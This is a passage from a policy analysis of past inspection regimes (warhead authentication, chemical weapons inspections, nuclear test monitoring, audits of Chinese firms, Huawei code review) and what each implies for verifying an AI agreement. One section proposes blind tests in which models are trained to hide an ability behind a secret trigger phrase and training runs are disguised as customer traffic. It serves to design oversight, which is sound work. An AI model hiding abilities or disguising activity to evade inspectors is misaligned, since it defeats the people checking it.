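
In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, gave 0.482. The gap was about six times the combined measurement error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the objects were a thin foil and a flat plate at opposite extremes of enrichment, and a cheat would offer a better fake. The researchers have not yet tried the circuit on plutonium or on fakes with the wrong shape. The neutron generator was unstable, and the main result comes only from the two days when it ran steadily. The 500 parts that inspectors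 could check do not include the detector, the cables or the generator, any of which someone could rig.

### Why no agreement has used these methods

The experts who designed the Trilateral system reported in 2002 that they had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. They were judging their own work, and authentication was unfinished. Even so, according to Shea, the United States and Russia were about to agree on a model treaty text in November 2001 and had largely settled the arrangements for one storage site in each country.

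They stopped mostly for political reasons. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and President Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. The separate deal on 34 tonnes of plutonium had drawn attention away. The two countries also disagreed on what to submit, since the Americans wanted to store whole warhead parts and the Russians wanted to melt theirs into balls first. Neither had committed money. The new administrations decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but by then there was no agreement that called for it.

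There was also little demand for it. American and Russian treaties limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to count, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

Fear of leaks may explain some of that reluctance. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) gives it as the reason nobody had put warhead authentication to practical use in more than fifty years. Engineers can make a leak less likely, but a government has to decide how much risk to accept.

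The Trilateral experts also left open what should happen after a red light. They planned their sampling around the loss of about 1 per cent of a stock, or ten containers in a store of 1,000. Inspectors would have to test about 260 at random for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If the machine wrongly failed 1 per cent of genuine objects, an honest host would get two or three red lights, and a host who had swapped ten containers for fakes would get about five. Repeating the measurement would help if the errors were random, but not if some harmless feature of a container caused them. The inspectors could not open the container to find out, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand how many red lights amount to a violation and what the host must then reveal.

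China took no part in the Trilateral Initiative, in which American and Russian experts spent six years working out what each could show the other. American and Chinese experts would have to work this out almost from the beginning, although researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy recently published a related method for checking warheads without revealing their design.

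## The chemical weapons inspectorate: proving competence and deciding by vote

China took no part in the warhead experiments, but both it and the United States have admitted chemical weapons inspectors for almost three decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons for every member, unlike the nuclear treaty, which lets some members keep theirs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that members comply. The convention had 193 members at the end of 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats* by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, and its main task now is to stop the weapons from coming back.

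### Inside a chemical plant

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents with almost no other use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk. States also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, because the same equipment could make weapons. Both the United States and China declare Schedule 1 facilities, according to the OPCW (2025).

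The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) describes how inspections work. Software picks sites according to risk and the date of the last visit. The OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice for a Schedule 1 site, 48 for Schedule 2 and 120 for the rest. Two to four inspectors usually come, and they can spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 at a Schedule 3 plant. They compare the company's declaration with its records and equipment, and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Five days is long enough to alter records, but chemical residue in a pipe is harder to remove than a model in a data centre, which could be deleted in minutes.

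Chemical weapons inspectors cannot account for every kilogram of chemicals the way nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. Trapp (2019), who spent 13 years at the OPCW, describes their method in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* as closer to risk assessment and spot checks.

The host can protect trade secrets through managed access, which lets it cover or withhold sensitive things as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. Suppose a company uses a secret catalyst to make a flame retardant in a reactor that could also make an ingredient of nerve gas. Under the Convention's confidentiality rules, as the OPCW quotes them, the host can point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The host therefore keeps the inspectors away from the catalyst store and the recipe.

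The inspectors still need to know what the reactor has made, so they ask for a wipe from inside it and a sample of its waste. Plant staff take both under their own safety rules, which is normal according to the OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The inspectors then run the samples through a portable instrument that separates the mixture and identifies each compound from the fragments it breaks into. Normally they could compare the results with large commercial libraries, which might identify the catalyst. In "restricted" mode, which the OPCW's sampling guidance mentions, they can use only the organisation's own database. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* quotes the original requirement, which was to record relevant chemicals and suppress everything else. If nothing matches, the inspectors have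 found no relevant chemicals and the catalyst stays confidential.

The method can miss an agent that is not in the database. Members first began to amend the schedules only after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. Black-box testing of an AI model has the same weakness.

### Limits in American law

The US Congress (1998) added restrictions in the law that implements the Convention. The president may refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security, a power that is still in the US Code. No sample that inspectors collect in the country may go to a laboratory abroad. An FBI agent accompanies every team. A plant's owner can refuse consent for any reason or none, and the government must then get a warrant. If another country has demanded the inspection because it suspects a violation, the judge needs probable cause to believe that somebody has broken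 the law, even though the inspection is meant to establish whether anybody has.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the treaty's American supporters objected to the president's veto and the rule on samples because they feared that the Convention would be weaker if other countries adopted similar provisions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China had received 710 inspections by March 2025. That shows regular access, but not how much the inspectors could see or whether their samples could leave China. Both countries, like every member, can also refuse individual inspectors under the Convention's *General Rules of Verification*.

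Because of the rule on samples, a Chinese official who suspected an American plant would have to rely on American laboratories or on whatever the inspectors' portable equipment found. AI inspectors would probably have to do all their testing in the host country too, because neither government is likely to let its companies' model weights go abroad.

### Why no government has demanded a challenge inspection

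Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, with only 12 hours' notice to the host. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, so an accused state would need 31 votes to keep inspectors out. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, not even the United States, which accused Iran of violations for years.

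When reports of new chemical attacks came from Syria in 2014, governments seem to have thought a challenge inspection too politically risky, according to Trapp. A botched inspection could also have damaged the procedure itself. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused would announce that it had been cleared, even though the accuser could still have good reason to suspect it. Suppose the accuser was 70 per cent sure of a violation, and the inspectors had a 40 per cent chance of detecting one if it existed and never made false accusations. After they found nothing, the accuser should still be 58 per cent sure.

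In 2013 the council had given member states an even stronger right to name suspect sites in Syria, because the council could not overrule their choices. No member state used that right either. Instead, the OPCW's director-general arranged two special missions with the Syrian government's consent. This got inspectors into the country, but member states had not negotiated the missions' rules or agreed on a standard of proof. Syria and Russia could therefore attack the procedure whenever they disliked a result.

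An AI agreement could let each side demand, say, six short-notice inspections a year without stating a reason. A demand would then be routine and less of an accusation.

### Grading the laboratories

If the inspectors cannot settle a question on site, they can send samples away. The Convention requires at least two laboratories to analyse them, and the OPCW uses only laboratories it has designated. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a designated laboratory needs accreditation for this kind of work and must normally take an OPCW test every year. Its three latest grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. If it falls short, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and stops sending it real samples.

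The tests are blind, so the chemists do not know what is in the vials. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, described one sample as a milky emulsion of watery and oily liquids, with suspect chemicals in each. It came with notes about a fictional inspection of a foreign pesticide plant, and Livermore's chemists had 15 days to report. One outside laboratory prepares the samples and another marks the answers. Britain's defence laboratory helped to prepare the 56th test and spent months checking the quality of the samples, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

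In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. Four laboratories, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C among their three latest grades. China's two laboratories had straight A's, as did Russia's two and Iran's one, while the US laboratory at Livermore had two A's and a B. It is hard to dismiss the grading as biased toward the West when laboratories in Japan and Poland received lower grades than Iran's.

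A laboratory with a good grade might still report dishonestly on a case its government cares about. The OPCW's own laboratory therefore relabels real samples and prepares control samples to send out with them. An analyst who reported whatever his government wanted would risk getting a control sample wrong.

Sending the same material to two laboratories also makes a false accusation much less likely. Suppose each laboratory detects a nerve agent 90 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one in 2 per cent of clean samples. If the OPCW accuses only when both agree, and their errors are independent, detection falls to 81 per cent but false alarms fall to 0.04 per cent. A government that put the chance of nerve agent at 20 per cent before testing should be 99.8 per cent sure after an accusation, compared with 92 per cent after a positive report from one laboratory. But if somebody had contaminated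 1 per cent of clean samples before they were divided, both laboratories would find the agent in those samples, and the government should be only 95 per cent sure after an accusation. A second laboratory cannot correct for tampering that happened before the sample was divided, so the OPCW has to guard the sample from the moment it is taken.

### What a blind test of AI evaluators might look like

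An organiser could take a set of similar models and train some of them to hide a forbidden ability, for example by failing at a task unless the request contains a secret phrase. It would then give all the models code numbers and send them to the evaluators, who would report by a deadline which ones had the ability. A second version could use data-centre records, some with a large training run disguised as customer traffic. American and Chinese experts could each prepare half of the cases, since each side would have good reason to make its cases hard for the other's evaluators.

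Such a test would let governments estimate the evaluators' detection and false-alarm rates, but it would take many models. If a team found eight of ten hidden abilities, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 per cent. If it wrongly flagged none of ten clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. To be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate was below 5 per cent, the organiser would need about 59 clean models and no false alarms.

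Chemists also have an easier task, because a nerve agent has the same structure whoever makes it. An ability that a test organiser hides in an AI model may be easier to find than one that a leading laboratory hides from real inspectors. The organiser would have to keep inventing new ways to hide abilities, and a good test result would go out of date sooner than it does for chemists.

### The dispute over Douma

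The OPCW uses well-tested laboratories, but its findings have still provoked a bitter argument. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed about 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto the balcony of a residential building. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission's mandate did not allow it to identify the attacker.

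Two inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed with how the OPCW handled it, and their documents reached the press. One, an engineer named Ian Henderson, wrote that the two cylinders found in Douma were more probably placed by hand than dropped from the air. That would suggest that the rebels had staged the attack, as Russia maintained. The other complained that the edited version of an early report overstated the evidence for chlorine.

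Russia and Syria also challenged the choice of witnesses and laboratories, the evidence for the number of victims, and findings that they said rested on assumptions. The OPCW replied to their objections in May 2019. Its inquiry into the leaks, published in February 2020, found that both inspectors had breached confidentiality. The director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the mission's conclusions. He said that Henderson had not been a member of the mission, and that the other inspector had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

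These are reasons to think the two men had incomplete information, but they do not show that Henderson's engineering was wrong. The mission's report answered him better with calculations by outside experts, who found the damage consistent with falling cylinders. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, having investigated the claim of staging and found no concrete support for it. A sceptic could still object that the OPCW was reviewing its own work. More evidence may emerge, because Syria's new government has promised full cooperation and the OPCW has had staff in the country continuously since October 2025 (OPCW, 2026).

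The OPCW might have done better to publish the dissent along with its reasons for rejecting it. Russia would have quoted the dissent, but it quoted the leaks anyway and also alleged a cover-up.

### Naming the guilty by majority

For its first 15 years the Executive Council decided almost everything by consensus, although its rules allow decisions by a two-thirds majority. According to Trapp, seeking consensus kept broad support but delayed urgent decisions. A patient approach also suited powerful members. When Russia and the United States were going to miss the 2012 deadline for destroying their own stockpiles, members spent more than a year negotiating a decision that required new timetables and regular reports. They avoided mentioning the treaty's article on sanctions.

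The consensus broke down over Syria. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, and Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. That November the United States co-sponsored a proposal in the Executive Council that blamed Syria for the attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, but the council could not agree. Britain then asked a special conference of all members to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible. In June 2018 the conference agreed by 82 votes to 24, with the United States in favour and China and Russia against. Five months later members voted 82 to 30 against a Chinese and Russian proposal on "preserving the integrity" of the OPCW.

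Opponents argued that the new power effectively amended the treaty and intruded on the Security Council, where China and Russia both have a veto. The first objection has some basis, since the Convention mostly leaves judgments about compliance to governments. But the Convention already provided for investigations of alleged use that would establish, if possible, where the weapons came from. The new team gathers evidence, and governments still decide what to do about it.

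The vote allowed investigators to name a perpetrator without Russia's permission. In 2020 they found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. This was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. To identify perpetrators outside Syria, the OPCW can only offer technical help to a member that asks. In July 2025 Ukraine requested a new independent mechanism to investigate alleged attacks there (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*).

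Deciding by vote also left the organisation more divided. The 2018 conference to review the treaty could not agree on a final document, and even the budget went to a vote, passing by 99 to 27. A state can also benefit from losing a vote. The Century Foundation reported that when Russia and Iran put forward their own plan for investigating in Syria, some Western diplomats suspected that the two countries might use its defeat to discredit later inspections.

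The accusations also failed to make Syria comply. SIPRI describes a decade of failed efforts that ended only when a new government took over. Relations in the OPCW then improved, and in 2025 members again agreed on the budget by consensus. China never turned against the organisation as a whole. *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) praises it as one of the most universal and effective international bodies.

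China would probably expect to lose similar votes in an AI inspectorate, while requiring both powers to agree would cause the same deadlock as in the Korean commission. A possible compromise is the rule for challenge inspections, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, so neither power could block one with only a few allies. But the American president can still refuse chemical inspectors on security grounds, so the United States might object to such a rule before China did.

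## Nuclear test monitoring: shared data, with the verdict left to governments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which watches for nuclear tests, gives its members the data and leaves each of them to decide whether anyone has broken the rules. Its members do not vote on who is to blame, as members of the chemical weapons organisation can. In February 2026 the United States used a reading from the CTBTO's network to accuse China of a secret nuclear test.

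### How the network works

The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans every nuclear explosion, however small. To check compliance, seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched waves in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified and operating, according to the organisation's executive secretary, Robert Floyd (2026). The treaty assigns 38 facilities to the United States and 12 to China, but the organisation did not certify the first Chinese one until late 2016.

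The stations send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna. Every member state can have the raw data and the centre's list of located events, so a government with good seismologists can redo the analysis from the beginning. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states.

A government that suspected a test could ask the other side for an explanation and then request an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 governments on the organisation's executive council would have to vote for the inspection, so 22 could stop it by abstaining. Under the chemical weapons rules, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council objects.

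The inspections are not available yet because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified, including the United States and China, the accuser and the accused in the 2026 dispute. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) attributes the rejection partly to senators' doubts that anyone could verify a ban in China and Russia. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

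The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a threshold roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the treaty also bans far smaller explosions, so Floyd (2025) overstated the network's reach in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* by claiming that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". He made the claim in October 2025, on the day Trump announced that the United States would resume testing.

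### Twenty years of practice before the treaty

The network's origins go back long before governments agreed to a ban. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. It brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War to work out how countries could exchange seismic data, not to negotiate a treaty.

They then tested their ideas in three large experiments. In 1984 the participating countries exchanged simple measurements, such as the time a wave arrived at a station. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves, and centres in Moscow, Washington, Stockholm and Canberra analysed them. In January 1995 the countries began sending data continuously to a prototype centre near Washington. Treaty negotiations had started a year earlier, so the diplomats could study a working system.

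American and Chinese specialists could start in a similar way before their governments agree on any limit, perhaps by exchanging power readings from university data centres and testing whether each side can identify the other's training runs. The seismologists had an advantage because their profession already shared earthquake data for ordinary science. They also had two decades to develop their methods, but an AI verification method that took that long would be designed for obsolete hardware.

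### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the US government "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests" (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China was preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and had conducted "one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020". He also said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. He gave no time of day or yield for the 2020 test, and no evidence.

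The organisation responded the same day. On the reported tests in the hundreds of tonnes, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) said the network had found nothing at that time "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement on 11 February when he rejected the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume nuclear testing.

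On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he put the test at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75. The reading came from Makanchi in Kazakhstan, one of the treaty network's stations. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

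In a second statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from this data alone.

The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first might have thought that the network had recorded nothing near the test site, or that the organisation had cleared China. China was able to use Floyd's words as a verdict, although he had no power to give one.

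Yeaw made his case more cautiously at the Geneva conference on 23 February, calling the event "a probable explosion based upon comparisons between historic explosions and earthquakes", the Star Tribune reported. China's ambassador there, Shen Jian, called the American charge "merely a pretext for resuming its own nuclear testing", according to Newsday. DiNanno had indeed raised it while explaining Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" with other countries. That is a reason to examine the American claim carefully, but it does not explain the signals at Makanchi, and China did not explain them either.

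### What independent seismologists found

Analysts compare two kinds of seismic wave to tell what caused a tremor. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. An earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side, because two blocks of rock slide past each other.

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, detected the 09:18 signal and found that its compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves. That can indicate an explosion, but NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can look the same, particularly when the evidence comes from one good station, and it could not "confirm or refute" the allegation. The signal was also very weak. China's ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami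 Work Group (2026). Ground motion increases tenfold with each whole step in magnitude, so the smallest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as much as this event.

Rombach thinks the first of the two signals came from a nuclear explosion and the second from the collapse of the cavity it left. A collapse should happen in the same place as the explosion, but Floyd's positions for the two signals are about 59 km apart. This counts against Rombach's explanation, though not decisively, because NORSAR warned that nobody could fix the location precisely.

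The size of the supposed explosion depends heavily on whether there was a cavity. The State Department estimated 10 tonnes from the seismic data, according to Rombach. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, found that a cavity in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so the real yield could have been 200 to 400 tonnes. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a factor of only about 5 to 10 for a long cavity like a tunnel, which would mean 50 to 100 tonnes. An analyst quoted in *Alleged Chinese nuclear blast may reignite testing* (Stone, 2026) thought a few tonnes of ordinary explosive, which the treaty would allow, could have caused the same shaking.

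Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are less powerful. But he gets that yield by assuming China used a cavity to hide an explosion, which is part of what the United States needs to prove.

### Why it matters how Washington found the date

Kitov re-examined the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020, knowing the alleged date but not the time. The organisation's reviewed list had only one event in the region on 22 June, a magnitude 3.87 tremor at 10:38. He used a program that searches for weak signals resembling those of earlier events nearby, and it found 12 events that day and 30 over the three days. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining. No analyst had reviewed them. The results do not settle what happened at 09:18, but they do show that the region has many tremors too small for the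 reviewed list.

With so many small tremors, a few may look like explosions by chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one harmless tremor in 100 looks as much like an explosion as the one at 09:18. If American analysts had searched 200 tremors for a suspicious one, they would have had an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one even if China had never tested. If a spy or an intercepted message had instead directed them to 22 June, and they had checked 12 tremors, the chance would have been only 11 per cent. The same signal would therefore be much stronger evidence in the second case.

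Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Other governments could check his interpretation against the shared data, but they could not check how Washington had chosen that day. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that no other government had confirmed the allegation as of 17 February.

China could also share evidence. Its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Stone that the network would surely have relevant recordings. If China released them now, a suspicious government might wonder whether someone had edited them. China could have prevented that suspicion by giving the organisation a cryptographic commitment to each day's recordings in 2020, without handing over the recordings themselves.

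An on-site inspection might have settled more, because inspectors could use gravity measurements and artificial vibrations to look for an underground cavity. But the United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, and by then the short-lived radioactive gases that reveal a recent test would have decayed. Inspections work best soon after an event, but governments may not yet have noticed anything suspicious by then.

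### What the organisation gains by not judging

The shared data narrowed the argument. The organisation confirmed that something had happened at 09:18, and seismologists outside both governments could test the American interpretation. One, quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, noticed a signal in the published American graph about ten seconds before the one that officials had lined up with past earthquakes. In Iraq, by contrast, UNSCOM had to rely on partial transcripts that Washington chose to send it.

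Sharing raw data with everyone also protects the organisation's independence, because a government that distrusts the staff in Vienna can do its own analysis. Staff who never rule on guilt are harder to accuse of bias. But they still have to describe what the sensors recorded, and the events of February 2026 showed how easily a description can be taken as a verdict. An AI inspectorate could agree on standard wording in advance, so that whenever it reported finding no violation, it also reported how large a violation it could have missed.

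The network is very good at recognizing large explosions but poor at identifying small ones. Analysts may be able to recognize smaller explosions at familiar test sites, where they can compare a new signal with old ones. Floyd told the Geneva conference that the technology to improve the network exists, at a cost (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to learn how to spot decoupled tests (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). If Chinese and other foreign seismologists had helped plan the experiment and recorded it themselves, they would have had more reason to accept the results.

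Seismologists can get data more easily than AI inspectors could. They can record a nuclear test's shock waves from other countries without the host's permission, and the waves reveal little about how the bomb works. A data centre's detailed logs could reveal a company's methods, so no AI developer would send them to every member of a treaty. An AI monitoring network could more safely share power readings, though these reveal far less.

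The organisation has wide support, with 187 signatories. Even the United States relied on one of its stations to make its accusation, although the Trump administration has opposed the treaty. But members have no agreed way to get from data to a decision. Governments that began with different suspicions of China could study the same weak signal and reasonably disagree.

The network kept running through the dispute, although in August the American contribution for 2026 was still pending. A host can also cut off its own stations. After an explosion during the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile in 2019, Russia switched off detectors along the expected path of the radioactive plume, according to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026). A station in Norway had already recorded the explosion. An AI inspectorate could not rely on sensors in a neighbouring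 country, because its sensors would be inside the host's data centres. The agreement would have to specify how quickly the host must restore a sensor that stops transmitting, and what the other side may conclude if it does not.

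## Companies under foreign inspection: Chinese audit papers, Huawei code and TikTok

Chinese companies have also let in foreign inspectors because they wanted to sell shares in New York or telephone equipment in Britain. None of these inspectors worked for a neutral body, but they examined confidential records and software, which are closer to what an AI inspector would have to examine than plutonium or seismic waves are.

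### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must publish accounts that an auditor has checked. The auditor keeps working papers, such as bank confirmations, contracts and interview notes, to show how it reached its opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects auditors by picking some of their audits and reading the papers. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years China did not let it inspect fully.

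Chinese authorities cited state secrets laws when they refused access to audit papers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). The papers of a state oil company or telephone network could well contain sensitive information, but American investors could not tell whether the refusal protected secrets or hid fraud. Other countries had legal obstacles too, and the PCAOB had still made agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities (quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China Hong Kong Determinations*).

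In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $310 million of sales. Later that year Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in companies' shares if the PCAOB found for three years running that Chinese authorities were obstructing inspections of their auditors. The PCAOB (2021) made its first such finding in December 2021. It named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, and the SEC identified more than 170 companies that used them, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*.

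American law fixed the penalty and the deadline in advance, and it didn't require proof that any of these companies had falsified its accounts. The IAEA's Board can also act when inspectors are unable to verify something, but only after its members vote to do so.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors could see complete audit papers with nothing blacked out, keep copies of what they needed, and interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

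The PCAOB then tested the agreement by sending 32 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks, according to Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China Based Companies*. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. The PCAOB (2022) says it deliberately picked audits of the kinds that China had refused to open before, including those of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit. They also asked for two batches of documents to take away, and Chinese officials delivered both on time.

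In December the PCAOB announced that it had gained full access. This removed the immediate risk that around 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, would have to leave American exchanges, according to Inquirer Business' *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (2022).

Eight audits were a small sample. If China had been willing to withhold papers in one audit out of ten, eight audits chosen at random would have missed every such case 43 per cent of the time. Choosing the most sensitive audits improved the odds of finding one. But the inspectors worked in Hong Kong with files that came from the mainland through Chinese officials, so they could not easily have noticed if someone had removed a paper beforehand. Interviews with the auditors gave them some protection against this.

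Some of the most sensitive companies were also leaving. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange.

In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it had inspected and in three of the four by PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, but it does not prove that the company's accounts were false. The inspectors had also picked audits partly for their risk, so seven out of eight is not a reliable failure rate for Chinese auditing in general. The PCAOB said before publication that it had found similar problems in first inspections elsewhere.

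China could still withdraw its cooperation, but the PCAOB can reverse its finding at any time, and Congress has shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. In 2025, however, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, but if it had become law, the United States might have had to renegotiate access with China. A verifier that depends on one country's legislature can be abolished even when the rivals have no dispute.

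### The inspection centre that Huawei paid for

In 2005 the British telephone company BT began a contract with Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment. British intelligence officials worried that China might use flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt calls. At the government's suggestion, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010 to look for such flaws.

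Huawei paid for the whole centre and employed its staff. In June 2013 the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure* that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The committee wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, instead. GCHQ answered that the centre's director, a former GCHQ official, had full control of budgets and hiring. The technical staff were all British and did not depend on anyone in China for their pay or promotion.

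The government reviewed the centre and decided to leave the staff on Huawei's payroll. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, so outsiders might not have been able to see the suppliers' code. As employees, the inspectors could also talk directly to the engineers who designed the equipment. But the review, summarized in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), recommended that GCHQ lead the selection of senior staff and chair a new oversight board.

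The board started work in 2014 with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. It normally decided by consensus, but GCHQ decided when members disagreed. The government vetted every inspector to the level it requires of its own intelligence officers, which usually took about six months. The government also paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

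These audits found mostly small lapses, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. In three cases, for example, the centre sent Huawei a report before the British side received it, though all three reports concerned minor flaws. The auditors did not judge the inspectors' technical skill, which GCHQ assessed separately.

### What "limited assurance" meant

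In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the risks to British national security from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated" (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*). Two years later it could offer "only limited assurance" of this (Computing, *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*).

The board detailed its doubts in 2019. The centre had reported several hundred flaws and other issues to British telephone companies the previous year. In one mobile base station, inspectors found 70 complete copies of a common piece of security software, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating back to 2006.

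Huawei's rules required programmers to use "safe" commands for copying data, which check that the data will fit. In some places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe command so that it ran the unsafe one. A reviewer who searched the code for unsafe commands could easily have missed this. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

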